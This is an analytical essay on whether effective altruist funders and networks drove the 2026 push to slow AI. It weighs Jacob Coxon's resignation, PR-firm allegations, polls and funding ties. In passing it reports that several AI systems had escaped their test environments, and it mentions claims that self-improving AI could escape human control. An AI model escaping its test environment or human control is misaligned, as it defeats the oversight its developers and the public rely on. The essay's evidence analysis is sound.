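Coxon's resignation is harder to classify, because he appeared to act alone. He is a 27-year-old mathematician who worked at OpenAI from 2023, and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. On the evening of 8 September he announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes a passage in which he wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that executives chose their words to sound sensible in the press but admitted their fear in private.

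Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that the researcher called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure of the race, but not fake. He thought that private companies should not be making such decisions alone. He also suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, which goes well beyond the July letter.

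The announcement was planned. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* notes that Coxon gave the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted, and interviews with *Wired*, *TIME* and Axios soon followed. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a software blog, says that the newspaper's story came out 18 minutes before the first post on X, and that three AI policy accounts quoted the thread within 15 minutes.

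Sceptics took these times as a sign of orchestration. paddo reads them as a press embargo, in which a journalist gets a story early and agrees to hold it until a set time, and says that anyone who leaves with a message does the same. That is a fair explanation of the newspaper's timing. The quick reposts are even less surprising, since the *Journal*'s story was already out. The three accounts had up to 18 + 15 = 33 minutes to notice it, which is enough time for people who follow AI policy all day. Four days later, three rival company chiefs backed Amodei's essay in less than nine hours, under their own names.

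### Goertzel's argument

Ben Goertzel set out his case against Coxon on 15 September. Goertzel thinks that the press had the story backwards. In his version, Coxon did not become alarmed by his work but was a "long-time AGI doomer" who joined the companies and then picked his moment, with help from a network that knew how to use the media. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most things people can.)

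The evidence for this begins in 2021, when Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that has reportedly taken money from two EA grant funds. Goertzel reports that in 2022 Coxon received $20,159 from a scholarship programme for work on the long-term future, funded by Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation. Goertzel takes the sum from the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that reads foundations' tax filings, and admits that the exact figure is now "online gossip", since the records of individual recipients no longer seem to be public. The programme certainly existed, and the report that Coxon received a scholarship is plausible, but the amount is unconfirmed.

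If the report is right, Coxon was probably interested in the long-term future before he joined OpenAI. This is Goertzel's best point, and it corrects the impression that Coxon was a programmer who suddenly became alarmed. It places him among people who share a belief, but it doesn't show that anybody helped him four years later.

Goertzel's main evidence for a network is that 80,000 Hours has encouraged people to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within. That advice fits Coxon's decision to join, but not his decision to leave after a few months and announce that he was quitting the industry. He had also spent about three years making OpenAI's models more capable, including work on GPT-4o, which would be a strange assignment if the people directing him wanted AI to slow down.

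His short stay at Anthropic looks more suspicious. He says he stayed four months, though Goertzel has seen reports of as little as six weeks. A critic could suspect that he joined in order to resign. But Anthropic has a reputation as the most cautious of the large AI companies, so a worried researcher had an obvious reason to move there and could quickly have been disappointed. Only a message from before he took the job could distinguish these two explanations.

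Goertzel also mentions, apparently as one more connection, that Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. That investment is evidence against coordination. Coxon's resignation embarrassed Anthropic before it had sold shares to the public, and a donor with money in the company had a financial reason to prevent it.

### Was he sincere?

Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, and so had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns equity in OpenAI, but the ban he suggested would be more likely to reduce the value of that equity than to raise it.

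He also told Axios that he had not known Anthropic to compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. Someone making up a scandal would hardly have volunteered this. Even Goertzel thinks his fears seem "heartfelt".

The evidence that Coxon meant what he said is therefore good. But sincere people can also hire publicists, so that evidence doesn't show who arranged his interviews.

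### The report about DEY.

On 24 September the technology publication Pirate Wires reported that a public relations firm called DEY. had been booking Coxon's interviews, though he had insisted he was not working with any third-party organisations. The claim circulated in a post on X, which SmokingJoe (2026) copied to the conservative forum Free Republic in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. The post describes DEY. as representing many prominent AI safety figures. One source "who had direct knowledge" also said the firm had booked Nate Soares, the head of Yudkowsky's institute, in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement.

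These are allegations by unnamed people. The post, as SmokingJoe reproduced it, includes no reply from Coxon, DEY. or Soares, and doesn't quote Coxon's denial or give its date. Pirate Wires is hardly neutral about EA, since its site also carries *Misanthropic Altruism*, a hostile essay on the movement. But it named a real firm that could contradict it, which a careful editor would not do on a mere rumour.

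Whether Coxon misled anybody depends on when he hired the publicity firm DEY. He went from obscurity to more than 100 million readers overnight and must have received far more requests than one person could answer. If he denied having help on 9 September and hired DEY. on 12 September, his denial was true when he made it. If DEY. arranged the exclusive with the *Wall Street Journal*, the denial was false. He might also have taken "third-party organisations" to mean campaign groups and not thought of a publicist, which would make his answer incomplete but not dishonest. Knowing who paid the firm would also be useful.

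The claim about Soares is the more serious one, because it implies that DEY. knew about the resignation beforehand and prepared another client to take advantage of it. But Soares co-wrote a well-known book on the subject and often gives interviews. If he has interviews booked in one week out of three, any given announcement has a one in three chance of falling in the same week as some of them. The allegation depends on the source knowing why DEY. made the bookings, and the post doesn't say how the source would know.

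### Whether the huge audience is evidence of a plan

By 13 September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views, according to paddo. Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI, also over safety, had reached 6 million, and Mrinank Sharma's February 2026 resignation from Anthropic had reached about 1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, likewise observed that others had already said much the same.

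A professional campaign could explain some of the difference, but there are other good explanations. Coxon told *Wired* it was "basically a question of timing", according to Gizmodo, because several AI systems had recently escaped their test environments. paddo gives more weight to the replies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right and put his own estimate of the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

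A publicist can book a television interview but can't easily get a senior employee like Hubinger to say in public that his company has no plan clearly on track to solve the problem. Hubinger used to work at Soares's institute and belongs to the same circle, which critics might cite as evidence of coordination, but one would also expect those ties if he simply shared Coxon's opinion. His reply looks like the second step in a preference cascade, a term paddo quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz using. The size of the audience therefore does little to show whether Coxon had secret help.

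### Which rung Coxon's resignation belongs on

The claim worth testing is that a firm or group helped Coxon plan the announcement before 8 September and that he concealed it. The alternative is that he arranged it himself and got help only afterwards, if at all. The numbers are again illustrative and start from 20%.

| Finding | Probability if undisclosed help | Probability if he arranged it himself | Likelihood ratio | Probability of undisclosed help so far |
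|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported scholarship in 2022 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.2 | 23% |
| Newspaper exclusive and quick reposts | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 31% |
| Pirate Wires' report | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 57% |

The scholarship barely changes the result. Someone with friends in AI safety is slightly more likely to know of a firm like DEY., but most people who received such scholarships have never needed such a firm. The exclusive and the reposts share a row because the exclusive largely explains the reposts.

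The probability depends almost entirely on how much the reader trusts Pirate Wires. A reader who expects a hostile outlet to print such a story on thin evidence might give the report a likelihood ratio of 1.5, for a probability of 40%. Someone who thinks no editor would name the firm without seeing documents might give it 10, for a probability of 82%.

The established facts place Coxon at the level of shared belief, with a press launch that he planned in advance. The allegation that he had undisclosed help is about as likely to be true as false. Nothing yet published points to hidden direction. The most useful document would be DEY.'s contract with Coxon, or the first email between them. If it dates from before 8 September, and he denied having help after that, the case moves up to undisclosed help. If it dates from the following week, he got help once the calls were coming in, as most people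 would. Showing hidden direction would require different evidence, such as a message from before the resignation in which somebody told him when to quit or what to write.

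## How to judge what would have happened without effective altruists

Even a signed contract proving that effective altruists had arranged Jacob Coxon's interviews wouldn't tell us how much the interviews changed. To influence an outcome is to make it different from what it would otherwise have been:

influence = outcome with effective altruists − outcome without them

In the *Politico* poll of September 2026, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. If 60% would have said so without EA, the movement accounts for 3 percentage points, however much it spent. If 30% would have, it accounts for 33 points, more than half of the total. No poll can measure what Americans would have thought without EA, so investigators have to estimate it.

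The subtraction does not count work that someone else was about to do. If a union had been ready to sponsor California's SB 1047, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) made no difference by sponsoring it, although it is still responsible for having done so. The subtraction can also hide differences in timing. Without Open Philanthropy's grants, which began in 2015, governments and universities might have started funding AI safety after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the field might look much the same today. In that case, effective altruists would still have brought the field forward by about seven years.

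Nadav Brandes's remark that without EA's pioneers nobody would take AI risk very seriously is too strong, since Representative Brad Sherman was giving speeches about the danger in 2007. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, made a safer claim. He told the news agency AFP, in a story that eNCA republished, that the movement is now large enough that "it's actually really influencing the world".

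### Substitutes for a world without EA

An investigator can look at places where the movement hardly exists, at the years before it took up AI, and at the weeks after events that it didn't cause. Economists use a method called difference in differences to compare changes over time between places. In an invented example, worry about AI rises from 40% to 60% in a country with many EA groups, and from 35% to 50% in a country with almost none. If worry in the first country would have risen by the same 15 points without EA, then EA could account for the remaining 20 − 15 = 5 points.

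This assumes that the two countries would otherwise have followed the same trend. It also assumes that EA had no effect in the second country, which is doubtful because anyone with an internet connection can read "AI 2027". If warnings from effective altruists caused some of the 15 points, the method underestimates the movement's influence.

### Worry about AI since 2012

Pollsters often change their questions about AI, so the few they have repeated are especially useful.

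| Pollster | Answer | Share of US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Monmouth University | Worried that AI could one day threaten the existence of the human race | 44% (2015), 55% (January 2023) |
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life | 37% (2021), 38% (December 2022), 52% (August 2023), 51% (2024), 50% (June 2025) |
| Gallup, with Bentley University | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2024), 31% (2025) |

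Monmouth's first figure dates from the year Open Philanthropy was just beginning to fund AI safety. It may still reflect some EA influence, because Elon Musk had been warning the public about AI since 2014 and had recommended Nick Bostrom's book. The European Commission's 2012 Eurobarometer survey comes closer to measuring opinion without EA, because effective altruists can't have had much influence on the answers. It found that about nine in ten people in the EU thought robots needed careful management, and that 60% wanted to ban them from caring for children, the elderly and disabled people. But people can object to robots as carers without fearing superintelligence.

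Pew's figure rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023. In those months millions of people tried ChatGPT for the first time, OpenAI released GPT-4, and the pause letter and the CAIS statement appeared, so we can't separate the effects of the technology and the warnings using the poll. Later years are more informative. Coefficient Giving's spending on AI safety roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, while Pew's figure fell by a point and Gallup's didn't change. If the grants drove public worry, more money should have produced more of it. This is only moderate evidence against Sacks, since most of the money paid for technical research and neither poll question mentions extinction.

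Pew also asked its question in 25 countries in 2025. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited about AI. The share was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50% each, with Australia, Brazil and Greece close behind, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%. EA has many members in the United States but few in Italy, Greece or Brazil, so a large EA movement can't be necessary for a public to worry about AI. South Korea also has few effective altruists, which suggests that the size of a country's EA movement is a poor guide to how worried its public is.

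### The polls of September 2026

The 63% in the *Politico* poll includes people with quite different degrees of fear. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate. Public First, a London research firm and not the American campaign group of that name, questioned 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September. Coxon had resigned five days before the polling began, and Dario Amodei had published his essay on pacing one day before, so respondents may have been more frightened than usual.

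Forlini cites this poll as a sign that hostility to AI has grown since the Trump administration began attacking EA. But the polling was already under way when the attacks began on 14 September, and one poll can't show growth.

Two later polls suggest that the worry lasted beyond that week. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) puts the share who hold that view at 64%, based on AP-NORC Center interviews with 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September.

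What people want done depends heavily on the choices they get.

| Poll | Answers |
|---|---|
| *Politico* | Pause, because AI is already "good enough": 48%. Keep developing it: 31% |
| Quinnipiac | Stop until somebody can evaluate the safety of powerful systems: 30%. Slow down: 47% |
| AP-NORC | AI is developing too fast: 64%. About right: 27%. Too slowly: 8% |

Nearly half of Americans chose a pause when the alternative was carrying on, but fewer than a third chose to stop when slowing down was also an option. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want AI development slowed rather than stopped. Most of the public is therefore closer to the companies, which talk about pacing development, than to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide ban. If effective altruists manufactured public opinion, they didn't persuade most people of the view held by the most alarmed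 among them.

The worry is also bipartisan. In the AP-NORC poll, 54% of Republicans and 76% of Democrats thought AI was moving too fast. In the *Politico* poll, 44% of Trump voters wanted a pause. Democrats worry more intensely, though. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

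Many people have worries that effective altruists did little to promote. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which concerned them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults want the government to make human control of AI a priority, and that about as many want it to protect workers. It also quotes a truck driver in rural Minnesota who pictures self-driving lorries running on the motorway all day and night, which is a reason to want AI to slow down that doesn't depend on a theory of superintelligence.

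Quinnipiac also asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53% expected more harm, little changed from March, even though the Hugging Face break-in, the employees' letter, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay all came between the two polls. This is good evidence that everyday dislike of AI has causes other than warnings about catastrophe. Fear of extinction may still have risen over the same months.

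### Whether warnings of extinction change minds

Experiments can show, on a small scale, what would have happened otherwise. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, reported three in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read different news headlines. Some presented AI as a catastrophic risk, others described present harms such as bias, and others described benefits. Because the assignment was random, differences in the groups' later answers must come from either the headlines or random variation.

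People who read about catastrophe became more concerned about it. Sacks can fairly cite this, since it shows that the kind of message effective altruists have paid for can work. But these readers stayed just as worried about present harms, and every group was much more concerned about present harms than about extinction. That counts against a common complaint from the left that talk of extinction distracts the public from discrimination and lost jobs.

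The experiments measured opinions soon after people had read a few headlines, so it is hard to say what a real campaign would achieve. Suppose a warning raises the share of worried people by 5 points among those who see it, 40% of adults see it, and half the effect fades. The national share then rises by 5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 1 point. A campaign that repeated its message for years might do better, but a single letter or video would explain little of Pew's 14-point rise.

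The finding about distraction also doesn't automatically apply to Congress. A person can worry about two dangers at once, but if a committee holds only one AI hearing in the spring and devotes it to extinction, it can't use that hearing to examine facial recognition.

### People with reasons of their own

Unions have wanted limits on AI mainly to protect jobs. Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023 and won rules on how studios may use AI in scripts. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, twice persuaded California's legislature to pass bills requiring a human operator in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Newsom vetoed both. We can explain these campaigns without EA. Effective altruists and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA did both support SB 1047, as did more than a hundred film and television figures in an open letter. But by then the actors had already gone on strike, partly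 over digital copies of their faces and voices.

Visual artists began suing makers of image generators in January 2023. Thousands of writers, musicians and actors later signed a statement against the unlicensed use of their work to train AI. Strict licensing rules could slow AI companies considerably, and people can support them without believing that AI is dangerous.

The Vatican published its Rome Call for AI Ethics in 2020, and Pope Francis asked for a binding international treaty on AI in his peace message for 2024. His successor, Leo XIV, said in May 2025 that he had chosen his name partly because of AI, since Leo XIII had written about the rights of workers during the industrial revolution. The Vatican's arguments about labour and human dignity come from Catholic social teaching, which is more than a century older than EA.

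Local opponents of data centres complain about electricity bills, water and noise. Data Center Watch, a research project that follows these disputes, estimated that such opposition blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025. Frontier models depend on these buildings, so a county that refuses one slightly restricts AI, whatever its reasons. Ortutay and Sanders note that data centres had become a prominent issue in major races before the midterm elections.

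Political figures on the left and right have also called for restrictions on AI. On the left, Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted to "pump the brakes" until the country had mandatory safeguards and a testing regime, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Bernie Sanders called for a halt to the building of data centres in December 2025, months before he promised a bill to pause AI. On the right, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, signed a call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025. That statement has a tie to EA because it was organised by the Future of Life Institute, which Jaan Tallinn co-founded, but Bannon had already been attacking Silicon Valley for years.

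Some people who want the AI race stopped are among EA's fiercest opponents. In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) lists the "out-of-control AI race" among the problems that Democrats must address, along with the climate and the war with Iran. Torres and Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of ideologies that includes effective altruism and longtermism, and Torres is founding an institute to oppose them. But Torres used to be a longtermist, so even this critic's interest in the AI race isn't fully independent of EA.

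### The scientists

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks. Hinton has said he changed his mind about the danger of AI in early 2023, when he came to think digital minds might learn better than biological ones. No grant or job connects that change to EA.

Bengio's case is less clear. He too says that ChatGPT changed his mind, but Open Philanthropy gave his institute in Montreal $2.4 million for safety research in 2017 and was among the first funders of LawZero, the nonprofit he started in 2025 to build safer AI. The 2017 grant came six years before he began warning the public, so it doesn't explain the timing well, though it may have made him familiar with the arguments. The LawZero funding can't explain his change of mind because it came afterward.

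Two famous scientists may be unusual, so a survey of the whole field is better evidence. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly bad and permanent, at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. Alexander uses the survey effectively to rebut the theory that AI companies invented the danger to promote their products.

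The survey is weaker evidence that researchers reached their opinions without EA. Katja Grace, who has long-standing ties to the movement, led it, and respondents could have read Bostrom at any time in the previous ten years. Worried researchers may also have been more willing to answer. Alexander points out that the company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. So they did not invent the danger to sell a product, but they could still have got the idea from Bostrom, whose book both Musk and Altman had praised before they helped to found OpenAI.

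Without EA, many people would probably still want to slow AI down, but they would ask for different things. Unions want jobs, artists want royalties, and neighbours of data centres want cheap electricity. None of those aims leads naturally to a reporting rule for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Effective altruists' influence is easier to see in detailed proposals about catastrophic risk than in the general wish to slow AI down.

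### Help for the companies

The same test applies to what effective altruists did for the companies that build frontier AI. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million, nearly a quarter of the roughly $130 million that OpenAI has since said it received in donations. The founding donors had promised $1 billion, so the grant mattered more than their pledge suggests. It also came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky.

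A later board tried to use its power in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman. Those who voted to dismiss him included Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley, who had helped to govern an EA charity. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Although EA's money had helped OpenAI to grow, board members with EA ties were unable to control it.

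Anthropic owes the movement's donors more. Tallinn led its first investment round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Its second raised $580 million in 2022, and about $500 million of that came from Sam Bankman-Fried's businesses. His share of the first two rounds was therefore:

500 ÷ (124 + 580) ≈ 71%

Bankman-Fried's investment in Anthropic was larger than the $330 million that Open Philanthropy had granted to the whole AI safety field by 2023. He expected a return, but the money still allowed Anthropic to train large models before ChatGPT had made investors eager to fund them. Google and Amazon both invested in 2023, so Anthropic might have found the money elsewhere a year later, though a year is a long delay in such a fast-moving industry.

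It is hard to say whether a stronger Anthropic makes restriction more or less likely. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long critique on LessWrong, CA23 (2026) concedes that the company has probably improved its competitors' safety practices and that commercial success helps it influence policy. But CA23 describes Anthropic's real strategy as racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then using its lead to do safety research. CA23 expects that lead to be under a month, which would leave little time for the research meant to justify the race.

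Effective altruists also supplied staff to AI companies. 80,000 Hours has long listed jobs at these companies. In 2024 a LessWrong user asked it to drop OpenAI from its job board, and it answered that it would keep listing jobs it thought useful for safety. Senior people have also moved to AI companies. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes nearly seven years at the grantmaker, where he eventually led a team that examined the beliefs behind its priorities. One early summary of those beliefs was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." He then joined Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. He says that he speaks only for himself, but he showed the post to the communications staff of both organisations before he published it.

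Critics could see his move as EA extending its reach into a company, or as a company absorbing a potential critic. His work somewhat supports the first reading, since he has argued for preparing to restrain AI development, but it doesn't show what he would have written as an outsider.

### The split over a pause

Holly Elmore worked at Rethink Priorities, an EA research group, before she began campaigning for a pause in 2023. She says many EA institutions didn't want to fund public advocacy because it might lose them their influence inside the AI companies. That motive is plausible, but a grantmaker might also refuse because it thinks that protests make a technical issue partisan, or that a pause would do harm.

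Some effective altruists did argue that it would. The EA Forum held a week of debate on the subject in September 2023. Elmore argued for appealing to the public, and Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued that a pause would backfire. Safety researchers learn from experimenting on new models, she wrote, so a pause would slow them too. Companies would also keep accumulating better chips and could advance quickly when the pause ended, and some work would move to countries without the rules.

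Evan Gaensbauer said in a comment on the Forum that effective altruists had "direly underestimated the public", while groups like PauseAI had not. The polls of 2026 support him, at least on the public's willingness to see AI slowed. If most Americans were open to a slowdown all along, the funders' caution led a movement with hundreds of millions of dollars to spend on AI to pass up an easy chance to campaign for one, which Sacks's theory doesn't predict.

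Elmore's explanation can now be tested. CAIS, which has depended heavily on Open Philanthropy's money, publicly attacked Anthropic in November 2026. If Coefficient keeps funding groups that do this, fear of offending Anthropic is a poor explanation for its refusals. If it drops CAIS while its other grants continue to grow, Elmore's explanation becomes much more likely.

### Williams's argument and the replies

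On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, the online magazine AI Frontiers published Connor Williams's essay on EA's ties to the AI industry. He argues that the movement is too close to the companies and, separately, that it is too willing to hand the future to AI. He wants humanists to take the lead instead.

The share sale made the charge of closeness much harder to dismiss. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, report that the sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, which makes a one per cent stake worth $15 billion. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, complains that many of the new millionaires and billionaires are effective altruists, openly or otherwise. Those who give their money away will become some of the largest donors to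 charities that are supposed to criticise AI companies. This matters even if nobody threatens a charity, because its director can see where next year's money may come from.

The charge about handing over the future is partly philosophical. Hendrycks (2026) had made a similar charge in September in *Suicidal Compassion*, saying that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it. Someone who counts all happiness equally and thinks AIs could be happy might judge a trillion contented machines to be worth more than eight billion people. An effective altruist can reply that AIs may not feel anything, that a future without people may be a loss that no amount of machine happiness makes up for, or that nobody has the right to gamble with other people's lives. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* is a book-length case for preventing human extinction.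 Critics would need a survey of members, or evidence from decisions at the companies, to show how many effective altruists would accept risking extinction for a universe of happy AIs.

Effective altruists had answered some of this before Williams wrote. Shanil Wijesinghe, who works at a Canadian nonprofit, told AFP that EA is "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement", whose members can interpret its values differently. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that they all want to hand the future to AI, but it doesn't address the money, since a movement whose members disagree can still depend on donors with a stake in one company. A better reply is that people with EA ties are among Anthropic's harshest critics, and that some of the groups campaigning hardest for limits have depended on EA grants. If humanists took the lead and those grants stopped, the campaign for restriction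 might weaken.

### Opponents with the same funders

CAIS published its "MisAnthropic Statement" on 18 November, the day before the shares began trading. According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. CAIS also says that the company weakened its safety policy in February by dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

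The statement is hard to reconcile with *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), which describes a united campaign and treats Anthropic's donations and the nonprofits' advocacy as parts of one network. If they were, one part of the network tried to damage another just before the largest share sale in history, when the founders' promised gifts to charity depended on the share price. A critic could answer that the quarrel was staged, but would need evidence that CAIS and Anthropic planned it together.

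The critics' timing deserves the same scrutiny. AI Frontiers, which had carried Hendrycks's attack in September, published Williams's essay the day after Hendrycks's organisation released its statement. The timing may have been planned, or everyone with something to say about Anthropic may have said it in the week of the sale. Nate Soares also wrote about Anthropic that week. In his LessWrong post *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he argues that anyone who builds superintelligence on the grounds that they can't stop the race has a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances.

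The divisions also extend to legislation. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has written about AI risk for years, judges the bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress "not clearly superior to passing nothing", because it would have overridden so much state law. He also credits Anthropic with bold stands and a relatively strong safety culture, and thinks that a company can be the best available and still not good enough.

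These people share a belief that AI could be catastrophic, and many share funders. They disagree about whether to join the companies or fight them, whether to ask for a pause, and which bill to support. Some run organised campaigns for restriction, usually under their own names, while others spent the same years helping Anthropic become a $1.5 trillion company. Anyone who blames or credits EA for the pressure to slow AI down should also subtract how much EA sped it up, and nobody has yet produced a good estimate of either effect.

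## Where the accusation came from

The same methods can trace the claim that effective altruists manufactured the AI scare. Written out, it has four premises:

1. The danger is much smaller than the warnings suggest.
2. A few donors with ties to EA paid for most of the warnings.
3. The warnings, more than AI itself, made people afraid.
4. The people behind the warnings want policies that suit themselves.

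The suspicion about motives is the oldest part of the accusation. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that Baptists and bootleggers had both supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because the bans were good for business. Accusers on the right have applied this idea to AI since 2023, but people on the left had complained about EA's money before then.

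### The earliest versions

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both studied existential risk, argued in their paper "Democratising Risk" that a few like-minded funders had too much power over their field. In November 2022, the week OpenAI released ChatGPT, Timnit Gebru wrote in *Wired* that EA money was pushing a dangerous brand of AI safety. All three wanted more public control over technology.

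Nirit Weiss-Blatt took up the subject in April 2023, within weeks of the pause letter, in a Techdirt article called "The AI Doomers' Playbook". In June the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, published "Why AI Will Save the World". He used Yandle's comparison, with worried researchers as the Baptists and company heads who wanted licences as the bootleggers, and said that professional AI safety experts "are paid to be doomers". In October his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" listed "existential risk" among the slogans of a "mass demoralization campaign". Andreessen could have got the point about pay from Weiss-Blatt or Gebru, but people commonly suspect anyone who warns of danger for a living, so the dates are weak evidence that he did.

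Weiss-Blatt did most of the original research on the money, and her total for Coefficient Giving roughly matches the grantmaker's own figures. She is less careful with her opponents' views. In an April 2026 Techdirt article, she writes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in their book that governments "must bomb labs suspected of developing AI". They actually propose a treaty, with force as a last resort against anyone who defies it.

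### Two charges from David Sacks

David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, brought the accusation into government on 14 October 2025, when he said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry, or one company in it, gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks was replying to a post by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, and held the company "principally responsible" for a wave of state rules that he said was hurting start-ups.

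Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, so it had some part in the wave of state AI regulation. But most of the law's duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which few start-ups have. States also considered many AI bills about deepfakes, chatbots and hiring, which have little to do with Anthropic's warnings. Dario Amodei was also concerned about AI's risks before he helped start Anthropic in 2021. He co-wrote a well-known paper on AI accidents in 2016.

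In November Sacks blamed EA's donors instead. According to Roytburg, he claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had paid for a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. Sacks relied on Weiss-Blatt's map of the field, which includes hundreds of university labs, nonprofits and blogs. She concluded that the movement was "top down", not grassroots. Matthew Adelstein, the student who writes about EA, answered that it was "more fragmented and less sinister". A map of grants can show that the money comes from the top, but not whether recipients got their opinions from the funders.

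Sacks's two charges can both be true if the donors are the Baptists and Anthropic is the bootlegger, but each charge requires different evidence. An email about using safety rules to hurt a competitor would support the charge against Anthropic without showing that Dustin Moskovitz bought anyone's opinion.

### Spring 2026

The Bull Moose Project's April report conflated the donors with the company. In the press release, Buzzetti describes the EA groups as "Backed by Anthropic". This gets the direction of the money largely wrong. Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety years before Anthropic existed, and the Bull Moose Project's own summary puts Moskovitz "at the center".

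That same week, the *New York Post* published the group's figures alongside an interview with Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, the advocacy group tied to the super PAC Leading the Future. Leamer complained of a "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism". Pixel Envy points out that the *Post* didn't say who funds Leamer's group. Appearing in the same article is only slight evidence that the two groups coordinated, since a reporter who had just read the report would naturally call someone who agrees with it.

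In May, the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) described the critics' best example of disguised advocacy, a group called Humans First. The group grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), with early funding from Open Philanthropy. In March it held a meeting in a New York church hall for people from both left and right. A month later it relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, a Trump ally who helped to organise the rally of 6 January 2021. On 18 May more than 60 Trump supporters, including Steve Bannon, signed its letter asking the president to have powerful new models examined and approved before release.

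The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* calls Humans First the "vehicle" that effective altruists needed to reach conservatives who distrusted them. Kremer replied that Moskovitz had not given to CAIS for several years, that Humans First was independent before she joined, and that "we have not taken any money from him". Her reply addresses Moskovitz's money but leaves open whether CAIS supported the group with money from other donors.

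The critics are right about where Humans First came from, and that history makes "grassroots" a generous description. But they haven't shown that CAIS still directs the group. A meeting co-organised by a prominent figure from the left-wing Sunrise Movement would be an unlikely way to start a conservative front, though the quick relaunch does look like a rebranding. The agreement that separated the group from CAIS, and a list of its donors since April, would show whether it is now independent.

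### The Pentagon posts and the memo

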